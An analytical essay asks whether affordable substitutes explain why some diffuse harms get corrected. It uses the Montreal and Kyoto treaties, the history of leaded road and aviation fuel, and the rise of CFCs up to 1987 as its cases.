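# Substitutes, economic entrenchment and the cost of correcting diffuse harms

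## The argument that substitutes decide which harms get corrected

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases that manufacturers sold from about 1930 for refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans, foams and solvents. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere and destroy ozone there, which lets through more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1987 governments agreed to cut CFCs in the Montreal Protocol, and from 1990 they tightened the treaty into a complete phase-out. In 1997 they agreed in the Kyoto Protocol to limit emissions of carbon dioxide and other gases that warm the climate. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, and world emissions kept rising.

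A common explanation for the difference is that CFCs had affordable substitutes and fossil fuels did not. A substitute here means anything that provides the same service without the harmful product. On this view, a society corrects a harm when an affordable substitute exists and mostly tolerates it otherwise. If that is right, it matters for any technology people come to depend on, including AI systems.

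### How its proponents put it

The plainest version comes from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Social Sciences & the Alternative Energy Future*: a few industries accounted for most ozone-depleting chemicals, close substitutes existed, and so fairly simple regulation could deal with the problem. MIT Technology Review's *Remembering the Montreal Protocol* (2007) draws the same contrast. The new compounds could more or less directly replace CFCs, while nothing easily replaces the burning of fossil fuels, which drives the economies of rich and poor countries alike. (Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators at Montreal, thought people made too much of this. He called the differences between the two problems "quantitative rather than qualitative".)

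Who owned the substitutes may matter as much as whether they existed. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) points out that the few firms making ozone-depleting chemicals also had the replacements. The economist Geoffrey Heal builds a version of the argument on this point. The critical issue, according to Heal and Kunreuther's *Tipping Climate Negotiations* (2011), was that DuPont, the largest CFC producer, developed a technology that made the end of CFCs profitable for it. On their account, DuPont's change of attitude brought the United States into the treaty, and many other countries followed, with payments to poor countries to cover their replacement costs. Heal's version therefore requires both a cheap substitute and an incumbent, meaning the firm that lives off the existing product, that can make money from the new one.

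In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) compares estimates of the two treaties' costs and benefits. He claims that the United States largely decided the fate of both treaties, and that it based its position largely on its own perceived costs and benefits. The estimates below are for the United States only, in billions of dollars (1985 dollars for Montreal, 1990 dollars for Kyoto).

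| | Benefits | Costs | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, all parties comply | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| Montreal, United States acts alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| Kyoto, all parties comply | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| Kyoto, United States acts alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |

The Montreal figures are US Environmental Protection Agency estimates from the time, and rest on a projection of over five million American skin cancer deaths by 2165 if nobody controlled CFCs. The Kyoto figures come from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, whose cost estimate ranged from $91 billion to $852 billion depending on how freely countries could trade emission permits. Sunstein uses these numbers to show roughly what officials and senators believed when they decided, and does not vouch for their accuracy.

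In his account, substitutes matter because they reduce costs. American industry softened its position in 1986, apparently because it had made progress on safe replacements, and the low expected cost then weakened resistance in business and government.

But swapping the two cost figures would not change which treaty paid off. At Kyoto's $325 billion, the Montreal Protocol would still have repaid the United States about eleven times over, and at Montreal's $21 billion, Kyoto would still have lost money. The gap between 1985 and 1990 dollars is far too small to change this. On these numbers, the treaties' benefits explain the different results, which is a problem for anyone who cites Sunstein to show that cheap substitutes made the difference.

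A weaker form of the argument can probably survive this. Kyoto's benefits were tiny because it required only modest cuts from rich countries and none from developing countries. Nordhaus and Boyer expected it to reduce warming by 0.03 °C by 2100. Cost was plausibly a large part of why governments would not promise more. With a cheap replacement for coal and oil, they might have agreed to deeper cuts across more countries, and the benefits would have been larger too.

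### Why treaties might form only where cooperation is cheap

The economist Scott Barrett developed a theory that fits this account. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), he starts from the fact that no outside authority can enforce a treaty between states, so a treaty lasts only if each member does better inside it than outside.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows the logic. Suppose each of 100 countries can cut its pollution at a cost of 9.5, and each cut is worth 1 to every country, including the one that makes it. If all of them cut, each comes out 90.5 ahead. But a country acting alone pays 9.5 to get 1, so none acts. A treaty among ten of them can last. Each member gets 10 for its 9.5, and if one left, the other nine would be paying 9.5 to get 9 and would stop cutting, so no member gains by leaving. The other ninety countries stay out and don't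 cut, because each gets 10 at no cost outside the treaty and would net only 1.5 by joining as the eleventh member.

Now let a substitute bring the cost down to 0.8. Every country cuts, and would have done so with no treaty at all.

The theory's dismal conclusion, as Eugenie Dugoua (2023) summarises it in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, is that large coalitions form only when cutting pollution costs little, which is also when countries would find it worthwhile to cut on their own. Economists have used the Montreal Protocol as the standard example. Sunstein's table partly supports this view, since it shows that the United States would have gained $1,352 billion by acting alone.

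Barrett's later work is less fatalistic than the summary suggests. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, found that full cooperation can fail with only three countries or hold with 200, depending on the problem. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argued that a climate treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance, perhaps through trade restrictions. The Montreal Protocol had trade restrictions and Kyoto did not, so Barrett's argument could explain much of the difference in their outcomes without reference to substitutes.

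Dugoua objects that most such models hold the cost of cutting pollution fixed. A rule that makes the old product more expensive can also prompt research into replacements, which economists call induced innovation. If it does, a modest treaty now lowers the cost of an ambitious one later. In the example above, the 9.5 would fall because countries had started cutting pollution.

### Diffuse harm and late discovery

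Ozone loss is a diffuse harm, meaning damage spread so thinly over many people or many years that no single victim has a strong reason to act. Sunstein cites a 1971 estimate that losing 1% of the ozone layer would cause 7,000 extra skin cancers a year. A person with one of those cancers could not tell it from any other skin cancer or trace it to anyone's deodorant, and she would have gained nothing noticeable by giving up her own.

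The people selling the product are in a different position. CFC exports earned Britain a good deal of foreign exchange, and Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the world's largest producers, had influence with the British government, which helped lead the opposition to controls. When a harm falls heavily on a few people, they will sue and lobby for years, even for an expensive remedy. When a harm is diffuse, the push for correction is weak and tends to succeed only where resistance is weaker still. Resistance depends heavily on cost, so having a cheap remedy matters most for diffuse harms. American consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half after the first warnings, and Sunstein thinks they did so partly because it cost them so little and partly because skin cancer is easy to picture.

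Diffuse harms also tend to be discovered late. Companies had been selling CFCs for more than forty years before Molina and Rowland published. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, called this general problem the dilemma of control. While a technology is young, people can still change its course but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes him as saying that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his thought, which includes several remedies, such as keeping other options open.

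Collingridge's idea of entrenchment explains why control gets costly. Over time, other equipment, skills, firms and habits develop around a technology, so removing it means changing them as well. This raises what he calls the control cost, the cost of applying a remedy once a decision about a technology proves mistaken.

In refrigeration, for example, engineers design a cooling circuit around the pressure and boiling point of a particular gas. One possible CFC replacement, HCFC-142b, was already in small-scale production before the treaty, but Dugoua notes that the industry did not consider it for refrigerators because its physical properties would have required changes to the equipment. A drop-in substitute works in existing equipment with little or no modification, so the control cost can stay low even when the discovery comes late.

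Fossil fuels are far more entrenched than ozone-depleting chemicals were. Daniel Magraw (2008), then president of the Center for International Environmental Law, objected that Sunstein had underestimated how many more activities cause climate change than ozone loss, and how many more kinds of measures are needed to address them.

### What it costs to end a product

The cost of ending a product has four main parts, which can vary independently of one another:

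- The extra price of the substitute, use by use. Replacing a CFC deodorant spray with a pump or a roll-on cost about nothing. For the uses that needed new chemicals, manufacturers around 1981 expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, according to Dugoua. The price also has to cover the research.
- The conversion of equipment. Heal and Kunreuther give the example of leaded petrol, where somebody had to adapt both refineries and car engines. The United States moved first and worked out the engine changes, which left later countries with little to pay for beyond their refineries. So this part can depend on who goes first.
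- The value lost on assets that owners retire early, often called stranded assets. A factory that closes at the end of its working life adds nothing here, and the same factory closed twenty years sooner may add a lot. This makes the timetable itself a cost item.
- The losses to incumbents beyond their plant, meaning profits, wages and local tax revenue. In 1986 DuPont made about half the CFCs sold in the United States, yet by figures Dugoua cites they brought in only 2.2% of its revenue and employed 0.9% of its staff.

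An economist adding up the cost to society would leave out some of the last item, because a rival may gain the sales that an incumbent loses. The incumbent will still fight to keep those sales, so a single total, such as Sunstein's $21 billion, is a poor guide to how much opposition to expect.

### Three claims inside one sentence

People who say "CFCs had substitutes" usually imply that the substitutes existed before the restriction, that they were affordable, and that their existence caused the success. Any of these claims could be true while another is false.

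Europe's response to CFCs is an obvious difficulty for the causal claim. Pump sprays worked as well there as in America, where the government banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. The European Community refused to follow, and as late as 1985 its leaders were accusing the Americans of scaremongering. A cheap alternative was evidently not enough to bring about a ban, at least where exporters had a lot to lose. The treaty's success doesn't show that substitutes caused it either, because the huge expected health benefits, the trade restrictions and the small number of producers could also explain it.

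Affordability depends on what one compares the price with. A refrigerant at five times the old price is expensive for the company buying it, but it can be a bargain for a country that expects to avoid millions of cancer deaths. Both descriptions fit CFC substitutes in the 1980s, so a writer can accurately call them affordable or unaffordable.

Historians and economists dispute whether the substitutes came before the treaty. Dugoua names Sunstein and Heal among those who hold that they did, but uses patent counts to argue that most of the work on them came after it. An essay in Dialogue Earth takes the opposite side, on the grounds that DuPont identified HFC-134a, the leading alternative, in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. Each side believes it is correcting a popular myth. Roger Pielke (2012) rejects what he describes as the conventional wisdom, that science, public demand and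 a treaty led, in that order, to the invention of substitutes. Dugoua describes the conventional story as one in which the substitutes were already available.

Some of this disagreement is about what "existed" means. Chemists had known the relevant molecules since the 1930s, on paper and in the laboratory. According to Dugoua, industry lacked a cheap way to produce them at scale, knowledge of their toxicity, and equipment that could use them.

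The rest is a real disagreement about cause, and it matters for policy. If substitutes have to exist before restrictions can work, a government has some reason to wait when a harmful product has none. But if restrictions are what lead companies to develop substitutes, waiting removes the incentive. The CFC manufacturers that had started looking for substitutes in the late 1970s stopped around 1981, when they saw little sign of regulation coming.

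## Leaded petrol, 1921 to the present

Leaded petrol is a good early test of these claims because other fuels that did the same job were on sale first. Researchers at General Motors (GM) discovered the lead additive in 1921. Japan finished removing it from road fuel in 1986, and Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol to motorists, stopped in July 2021. The price of substitutes explains little of the 35-year gap between Japan and Algeria.

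### Knock, octane and the alternatives of the 1920s

A petrol engine compresses fuel and air in a cylinder and then lights the mixture with a spark. More compression gets more power out of each gallon. But if the compression is too high for the fuel, part of the mixture ignites on its own before the flame reaches it. This is called knock, and it makes a metallic rattle, wastes power and can damage the engine. A fuel's octane rating measures how well it resists knock, so higher compression requires higher-octane fuel.

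Tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, raises the octane of petrol. In the heat of the engine, it breaks down into fine particles that interrupt the reactions that cause knock. GM researchers in Dayton, Ohio, discovered its effect on knock on 9 December 1921, after five years of trying different additives. Two to four grams were enough for a gallon of petrol and cost about a penny, according to *ETHYL*, a history of the additive (Kovarik, 2005).

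There were several alternatives to lead. Ethyl alcohol had the same effect as lead when it made up 10–20% of the fuel, and a US Commerce Department report of 1925 noted that two dozen other industrial countries routinely used it. Standard Oil sold a benzene blend that was so well established around Baltimore and Washington that the company could not replace it with leaded petrol. Sun Oil made a high-octane petrol from a different kind of crude oil. Refiners were also starting to use thermal cracking, which breaks up heavy oil molecules with heat and yields higher-octane petrol.

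GM knew about these options. Thomas Midgley, who ran the search for additives, called alcohol "the fuel of the future" in an internal memo. In 1923 he also calculated that GM could capture 20% of the petrol market with lead and make 3 cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year. In October 1924 lead poisoning killed five workers in one week at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey that made the additive. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales. In April 1925 Midgley told a meeting of chemists that no other known material could do what lead did.

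Alice Hamilton, a Harvard expert on industrial poisons, said there were thousands of better things than lead to put in petrol. But in January 1926 a committee of medical experts reported to the government that it saw no good grounds for a ban on leaded petrol. The committee warned that wider use might be more dangerous and asked for further research. Independent research then stalled for about forty years.

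Kovarik concludes that the industry lied about alternatives, and the company memos he cites support him. It is less clear whether the alternatives were affordable. The Ford Motor Company told a committee member that alcohol cost 10 to 20 cents a gallon to make. At that price, the alcohol in a 10% blend would have cost one or two cents per gallon of fuel, partly offset by the petrol it replaced. However, this estimate came from a competitor of GM. Midgley's figures also imply a national market of about 6 billion gallons a year, so a 10% blend everywhere would have taken 600 million gallons of alcohol. It is unclear whether distillers could have supplied that much at Ford's price. So a substitute existed and might have cost a little more than lead, but GM expected to make its money from lead.

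### Engines and refineries that assumed lead

Within a few years nearly all American petrol contained lead, and carmakers built higher-compression engines that depended on it. Refiners could use lead to raise octane for a penny, so they had less reason to install reformers and isomerisation units, which rearrange the molecules in petrol into higher-octane forms, and many small refineries never installed them.

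Engine makers also came to rely on lead without planning to. An exhaust valve closes against a metal ring called the valve seat, and lead deposits cushion the contact, so manufacturers could leave the seats unhardened. Without lead, an unhardened seat can wear away at sustained high speeds and under heavy loads, a fault known as valve-seat recession.

This is entrenchment in Collingridge's sense, but it was weaker than people had feared. In the mid-1970s the US Army switched trucks, motorcycles, generators and construction equipment to unleaded petrol and found no detectable increase in valve trouble. The US Postal Service switched its heavy trucks in 1980, and its maintenance records showed nothing abnormal either. *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985), a study for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), reports both cases. *Air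 Pollution* (1986), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, notes that the EPA thought older engines needed only 0.04 to 0.07 grams of lead per gallon. Refiners had been adding about thirty times that much or more.

### How smog rules created a market for unleaded petrol

The first effective American measure against leaded petrol was aimed at smog. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required 90% cuts in three car pollutants: carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides and unburned hydrocarbons. To achieve this, GM preferred the catalytic converter, a device in the exhaust pipe where the pollutants react on a platinum surface to form less harmful gases.

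Lead coats the platinum in a catalytic converter, so the exhaust gases can no longer reach it. In the newer converters of the early 1980s, this damage raised hydrocarbon emissions by 500%, carbon monoxide by 300% and nitrogen oxides by 100%, according to Schwartz and colleagues. Cars with converters therefore needed unleaded fuel. The EPA required all but the smallest filling stations to offer it from July 1974, and required carmakers to design fuel inlets that accepted only the unleaded nozzle. Converters became standard with the 1975 model year.

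From then on, demand shifted from leaded to unleaded petrol as new cars replaced old ones. This turnover reduced the lead in petrol more than the limits on lead did. In *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, Newell and Rogers (2003) attribute about 36% of the fall in petrol lead between 1979 and 1988 to the limits on refineries. Most of the rest came from the turnover of cars.

GM was also no longer in the lead business. It had sold lead through the Ethyl Corporation, a joint venture with Standard Oil, until the two companies sold Ethyl in 1962. By then GM had been working on catalytic converters for at least four years. A carmaker that still earned money on every leaded gallon would probably have been slower to recommend a device that lead destroys. Heal makes a similar argument about DuPont and CFCs.

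### Limits based on health

The EPA was meanwhile trying to restrict lead because it is poisonous. On 28 November 1973 it announced a phase-out covering all grades of petrol, and planned to cut the average lead content from 2.2 grams per gallon to 1.7 in 1975 and 0.5 in 1979. Ethyl sued, and in late 1974 a panel of appeal judges struck down the rules as "arbitrary and capricious". The full court reversed that decision in 1976, holding that the EPA could act as a precaution without first proving actual harm. After further postponements, the first limit took effect in October 1979.

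| Date | Limit for most refineries, grams per gallon | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | 0.5, or 0.8 in the first year for refineries that made enough extra unleaded petrol | Average over all petrol |
| November 1982 | 1.1 | Leaded petrol only |
| July 1985 | 0.5 | Leaded petrol only |
| January 1986 | 0.1 | Leaded petrol only |
| January 1996 | Ban for road vehicles | |

The 1979 limit was an average of 0.5 grams of lead per gallon over all the petrol a refinery produced, while the 1982 limit was 1.1 grams per gallon of leaded petrol. Under the 1979 limit, a refinery whose output was half unleaded could put 1.0 gram in each leaded gallon, and if its output became three-quarters unleaded, it could put in 2.0 grams. The switch to unleaded petrol therefore would not reduce the total amount of lead it was allowed to use. Under the 1982 limit, the total allowed fell as leaded sales fell.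 Despite its higher figure, the 1982 limit was stricter for any refinery where leaded petrol made up less than about 45% of output.

Small refineries had looser lead limits until July 1983. The smallest could average 2.65 grams per gallon across all their petrol, more than the national average before regulation began.

The health evidence grew stronger during these years. Lead in American petrol fell by 50% between 1976 and 1980, and lead in Americans' blood by 37%, according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Phase Out of Leaded Gasoline Evidence*, which summarises a 1983 medical study. Schwartz and colleagues found that the two also moved together seasonally, rising in summer when people drove more. In experiments, researchers gave petrol lead a distinctive mix of isotopes to make it recognisable in blood. The results agreed with the statistical estimate that petrol supplied about half of the lead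 in Americans' blood in the 1970s.

### Why refiners came to defend the rules

In August 1981 the Reagan White House announced a review of the lead limits that was widely expected to weaken them. In October 1982 the EPA tightened them instead. Loeb's history of the episode, *Leading the Charge*, examines why many refiners dropped their decades-long opposition to regulation just when they seemed about to win.

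One reason he gives is that the public was firmly against deregulation. The other is that refiners that had already paid for equipment to make octane without lead realised that weaker limits would help only the competitors that hadn't. Newell and Rogers add that these firms wanted to end the exemptions for small refineries, which made up about 60% of the total. The manufacturers of lead additives still opposed limits, arguing that they were unnecessary because lead was already disappearing from petrol.

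The 1979 limits had helped create business support for the 1982 limits. An estimate of industry opposition made in 1973 would have been badly wrong by 1982. The firms were mostly the same, but some now had investments that the rules protected.

The administration still wanted to give small refineries some relief, so it let refineries trade lead rights. A refinery that used less lead than its limit allowed could sell the unused amount to one that used more.

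### Trading and banking lead rights

Suppose a modern refinery and an older one each make 100 million gallons of leaded petrol in a quarter. A limit of 1.1 grams per gallon allows each to use 110 million grams of lead. Replacing lead costs the modern refinery half a cent per gram and the older one a cent.

The modern refinery cuts the lead in its petrol to 1.0 gram per gallon. This costs it $50,000, and it sells the rights to the 10 million grams it didn't use to the older refinery for $75,000. The older refinery can now make petrol with 1.2 grams per gallon, and avoids spending $100,000 on replacing lead. Each ends up $25,000 better off, and together they still use 220 million grams. The costs are invented, but the price of three-quarters of a cent per gram is realistic, as lead rights typically sold for under a cent per gram at the time.

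In 1985 the EPA also let refineries save unused rights for later, which it called banking. A refinery that made 100 million gallons at 0.3 grams in late 1985, when the limit was 0.5, could bank 20 million grams. In 1986, with the limit down to 0.1, those rights would let it make another 100 million gallons at 0.3, giving it more time to install new equipment. Total lead over the whole period was the same, but more of the reduction came early. The price of rights rose to between 2 and 5 cents per gram.

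The lead rights that refineries traded grew from about 7% of all the lead in use in 1983 to over 50% in 1987. Newell and Rogers say trading and banking saved hundreds of millions of dollars compared with uniform limits, though the figure is rough because the EPA did not systematically collect prices. The agency had predicted that banking alone would save up to $226 million, assuming refineries would bank 9.1 billion grams, but they banked 10.6 billion.

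Newell and Rogers also describe Kerr and Newell's study of when refineries installed isomerisation units. Refineries adopted the technology faster as the limits tightened. Under trading, adoption shifted toward refineries that could install it cheaply, as economists would expect.

This is good evidence that regulation spreads existing substitutes, but much weaker evidence that it produces new ones. Isomerisation already existed, and Kerr and Newell did not test whether trading led to more invention, or even to more adoption overall. A uniform limit might have forced more refineries to buy the equipment, at a higher total cost. In the final phase-down, isomerisation supplied about 40% of the octane that lead had provided. Additives such as MTBE, which later caused other problems, supplied about a third, and other refinery processes supplied most of the rest.

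Trading also brought more violations. Because the limit was an amount per gallon, anyone who added lead-free liquid to leaded petrol created new rights. For example, mixing 10 gallons of alcohol into 100 gallons of leaded petrol produced 10 more gallons, which at the 1.1-gram limit gave the blender 11 grams of rights to sell. Large service stations began doing this, and about 300 of these blenders were reporting trades by the start of 1985 and about 600 a year later. The EPA had expected reports from some 250 refineries.

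The blenders' reports were full of errors, and some sellers disappeared before the EPA discovered that their rights were invalid. Other firms claimed rights for petrol they had never made. The EPA issued 71 violation notices through 1986, with proposed penalties of $17.8 million. After it began auditing refineries, it issued 17 notices in 1987, with proposed penalties of over $54 million. Newell and Rogers think a fixed allocation of rights, or a rule admitting only ordinary refineries, could have prevented much of this. They add that blending seems to have been a cheap way to reduce lead, so excluding the blenders would have raised the cost of doing so.

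### The EPA's 1985 study

The study by Schwartz and colleagues was the EPA's analysis of the cut to 0.1 grams. To estimate the cost, they used a computer model of American refining that finds the cheapest way to make a given set of products. They ran it with a limit of 1.1 grams and again with 0.1, and took the difference. The estimates for 1986, in millions of 1983 dollars, were:

| | 1986 |
|---|---|
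| Children's medical care and remedial schooling | 600 |
| Adult blood pressure and related disease | 5,897 |
| Less pollution from damaged converters | 222 |
| Lower vehicle maintenance costs | 914 |
| Better fuel economy | 187 |
| Extra refining costs | −608 |
| Net benefit | 7,213 |

Most of the total benefit comes from lower blood pressure, which is the weakest part of the estimate. The blood pressure estimate relies on medical studies that were very new at the time, covers only men aged 40 to 59, and depends heavily on valuing each death avoided at $1 million. The EPA did not rely on it when setting the limit. Without it, the net benefit is still $1.3 billion.

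The estimate for children is probably much too low. It counts $3,500 for each child the rule would keep below the official danger level for blood lead. That amount covers medical care and some extra teaching, but not permanent damage to a child's intelligence. The estimate also leaves out any benefit to children who were already below that level.

The rule would have paid for itself even without any health benefits. Lead and the chemicals added with it corrode exhaust systems and foul spark plugs, so the savings on maintenance and fuel came to $1.1 billion, against refining costs of $608 million. By 1985, replacing lead made motorists as a group better off.

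About 15.5% of the cars that needed unleaded petrol were running on leaded, and the rate was rising. Unleaded cost about 7 cents a gallon more at the pump, though it cost under 2 cents more to produce. The EPA attributed the larger gap at the pump to retailers' marketing. For someone driving 10,000 miles a year at 20 miles per gallon, leaded fuel saved $35 at the pump but added around $17 in maintenance, which came later and was harder to notice. Neither figure included the damage to other people's children. Cutting lead to 0.1 grams per gallon would make leaded petrol more expensive to produce than unleaded, and the EPA expected this to eliminate 80% of the misuse.

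The study mainly made the final cut faster and deeper. Catalytic converters, the 1976 court ruling and the 1982 limits all came before it. These dates support the Center for Progressive Regulation's objection to some economists' view that the study proves cost-benefit analysis leads to better regulation. The Center argues that the analysis played only a secondary role, late in the phase-out.

The EPA also considered a complete ban on lead starting in 1988, which it estimated would cost another $149 million and bring benefits of $193 million to $635 million. But it was still worried about valve seats and asked for more evidence on them when it announced the new limits in March 1985. The ban did not come until 1996, when leaded fuel was down to 0.6% of sales.

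### Why other countries took decades

Phasing out lead should have been easier for other countries, since American carmakers had already adapted their engines to unleaded petrol. In 1999, the EPA's *Implementer's Guide to Phasing Out Lead in Gasoline* put the refining cost at 0.5 to 2 US cents per litre, or $5 to $20 a year for a car that burns 1,000 litres annually. The guide projected that savings on maintenance would more than cover this. The World Bank had recommended a worldwide phase-out in 1996, estimating that the savings in health care would be over ten times the cost.

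The European Community did not ban most leaded petrol until 2000. In 2001, twenty-five sub-Saharan African countries agreed on a plan to phase it out. Iraq and Jordan were still using it when Kovarik wrote in 2005.

Refinery investment explains part of the delay. A cost of a cent or two per litre is an average spread over many years, but a refinery has to buy its new equipment at the start. A basic refinery may need a lot of equipment, and where the state owns the refinery, the government that bans lead also has to pay for it. Small American refineries had trouble with the 1979 limits, which shows that the initial investment can be a serious obstacle even when the average cost is low. Still, a country could import unleaded petrol or high-octane ingredients while it rebuilt, so the investment seems to explain a delay of several years better than one of several decades.

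False beliefs about cars also hindered the switch to unleaded petrol. The EPA's guide says that officials and the public in many countries believed older engines would be damaged without lead. Such damage affected a negligible share of vehicles, and a mechanic could repair it by fitting hardened valve seats. Another common belief was that only cars with catalytic converters could use unleaded petrol, perhaps because converters and unleaded fuel were introduced together in the United States. Anyone who believed this would see no point in selling unleaded petrol in a country full of old cars without converters.

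According to the guide, organisations with a financial interest in leaded petrol sometimes encouraged these beliefs. In 2010 Innospec, the additive manufacturer formerly called Octel, pleaded guilty in American and British courts to bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia to protect its sales.

The most important difference was probably that many countries had no equivalent of the American smog rules. Lead poisoning from petrol is a diffuse harm. Parents can't see that a child would have scored a few points higher on an intelligence test without the lead, so few people demand action. American drivers got unleaded petrol because of a separate campaign against visible smog, and the fight over lead became easier once the fuel was widely available. Elsewhere, governments often had to act because of lead alone, and the sellers who opposed them paid much closer attention than the public did. A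 cheap substitute was available throughout, but countries generally didn't switch until a government required it.

### Aviation fuel

Small piston-engine aircraft still use leaded petrol, in large part because they lack a good substitute. The standard fuel is 100-octane low-lead (100LL). About 175,000 active American aircraft depend on it, and they burned around 180 million gallons in 2023, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Transition Plan to Unleaded Aviation Gasoline* (2026).

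Unleaded fuels with lower octane already work in most low-performance aircraft, but high-performance engines need higher octane. The FAA has supported research on unleaded fuels for these engines since the early 1990s, and an industry group evaluated 279 experimental fuels. The agency has concluded that a drop-in replacement for 100LL isn't feasible, partly because the specification for 100LL includes lead. Researchers also found no unleaded fuel that met the rest of the specification and satisfied every engine.

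Three high-octane unleaded fuels are now in competition:

| Fuel | Developer | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| G100UL | GAMI | FAA approval for all spark-ignition engines and aeroplanes; on sale at four airports as of the summer |
| 100R | Swift Fuels | FAA approval for a growing list of aircraft; fleet-wide authorisation expected in 2027 |
| UL100 | LyondellBasell and VP Racing | Still in testing; fleet-wide authorisation expected in 2027 |

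Approvals for 100R have grown quickly. The FAA added more than 1,200 engine models and 1,600 airframes in July (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Expands Approval List For Swift Fuels' 100R Unleaded Avgas*), and European regulators extended their own approvals in October (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Expands Swift 100R Approvals in Europe*).

Approval has not led to widespread use, and G100UL shows why. Its developer, GAMI, wrote the specification itself, but airports and fuel distributors prefer an industry standard reviewed by other experts, partly because of warranties and liability. Before each aircraft can use a new fuel, the FAA also requires at least a new label by the tank, a handbook supplement and a logbook entry. Most owners need a mechanic for this, and some aircraft may need new engine parts.

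All three developers support mixing their unleaded fuel with 100LL, but none supports mixing it with a competitor's (Ryan, 2026, *Final Unleaded Avgas Transition Plan Is Here*). A pilot could fill up with one unleaded fuel at home and find only an incompatible one at the next airport. Until one unleaded fuel becomes standard, aircraft owners have a good reason to keep using leaded fuel. Montgomery-Gibbs Executive Airport in San Diego sold over a million gallons of leaded fuel in two years while also offering an unleaded alternative (Walsh, 2026, *San Diego Airport Tops U.S. in Leaded Avgas Sales*).

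Regulation has been weak as well. The 1996 ban covered only road vehicles, and the EPA did not formally find that lead from aircraft endangers public health until 2023. That finding obliges the FAA to set fuel standards. In 2024, though, Congress told the FAA to stop airports from restricting 100LL until an acceptable replacement is available or until the end of 2030 (2032 in Alaska), whichever comes first.

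It is doubtful that the country will meet this deadline. The FAA doesn't expect to publish a detailed schedule for the national switch until late 2027. *FAA Plans Updated Unleaded Avgas Roadmap* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency's deputy administrator called the timetable aggressive in July. AOPA, the main association of American aircraft owners, reported that he had suggested it could run past 2030. In March, *Comments to FAA on Unleaded Aviation Gas*, by the environmental law group Earthjustice, had already objected to any delay, citing the EPA's finding of danger to health. Colorado has its own 2030 timeline, and *Boulder Adds UL94 Under Transition Plan* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Boulder's airport has begun selling a 94-octane unleaded fuel.

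The supply of tetraethyl lead may run out first, because one company provides all of it for the American market and has indicated that it will eventually stop production. The FAA says the only other potential sources could leave the country relying on suppliers such as China.

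## CFCs before the Montreal Protocol, 1928 to 1987

Leaded petrol had alternatives on sale from the beginning, but the availability of CFC substitutes varied by use. By the mid-1980s, manufacturers could make most spray cans without CFCs at little or no extra cost, while car air conditioners and electronics factories still had no proven replacement. People who argue over whether CFCs "had substitutes" are often talking about different uses.

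### A safe gas for refrigerators

A refrigerator cools by evaporating a liquid inside a sealed circuit, which absorbs heat, and then compressing the vapour until it turns back into liquid outside the cabinet. Some refrigerants of the 1920s were toxic or flammable, so leaks could be dangerous. In 1928 Thomas Midgley, who had run GM's search for the lead additive, and his colleagues Albert Henne and Robert McNary found a safer option in CFCs, which a Belgian chemist had first made in the 1890s. CFC molecules contain only carbon, chlorine and fluorine, and they are unusually stable. They don't burn or corrode metal, and they have very low toxicity. DuPont, GM's partner, began selling them in December 1930 under the name Freon, as Phillips recounts in *Du Pont Introduces Freon*.

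Over the next four decades DuPont and other producers promoted many more uses for CFCs, which Andersen, Sherman and colleagues (2018) describe in *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*. They pushed hairspray out of cans, expanded plastic into foam, cleaned circuit boards, and cooled buildings and cars. By 1974 cosmetic and household sprays accounted for about half of world emissions, weighted by the damage each chemical does to ozone.

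The hypothesis that Molina and Rowland published that year depended on the same stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen. Hardly anything in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees their chlorine. The chlorine converts ozone into ordinary oxygen without being used up, so a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. The British scientist James Lovelock had already found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the air.

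### Spray cans

American companies began to abandon CFC sprays before the federal government required it. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs as propellants, and other large consumer brands followed. Oregon banned CFC sprays. Andersen and colleagues report that almost every American company had switched by the time of the 1978 federal ban. Dugoua notes that Canada, Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries also banned CFC sprays that year. According to Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer*, Congress dealt first with the uses that had ready substitutes and put off the rest.

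Besides pumps, sticks and roll-ons, the main replacement was a hydrocarbon propellant, which was so much cheaper than CFCs that manufacturers led the switch in Mexico. Delegates disputed the saving at a workshop on CFCs that the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) held in Rome in May 1986. According to UNEP's *Report of the First Part of the Workshop* (1986), an American study put the saving from hydrocarbons at $165 million. An American delegate said the study had weaknesses, and a British delegate saw no evidence that regulation had produced a net gain. Delegates also disagreed about whether shoppers could tell the difference.

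Hydrocarbons are flammable. They had caused serious incidents in American filling plants and warehouses, and insurance costs had risen. Some companies couldn't use them at all because of where their factories stood. The fire risk may explain part of Europe's reluctance to give up CFC sprays, but probably not most of it, since the European sprays sold in the United States were already free of CFCs. In 1987, cosmetic and household sprays still made up more than a third of world use of ozone-depleting chemicals, again weighted by damage.

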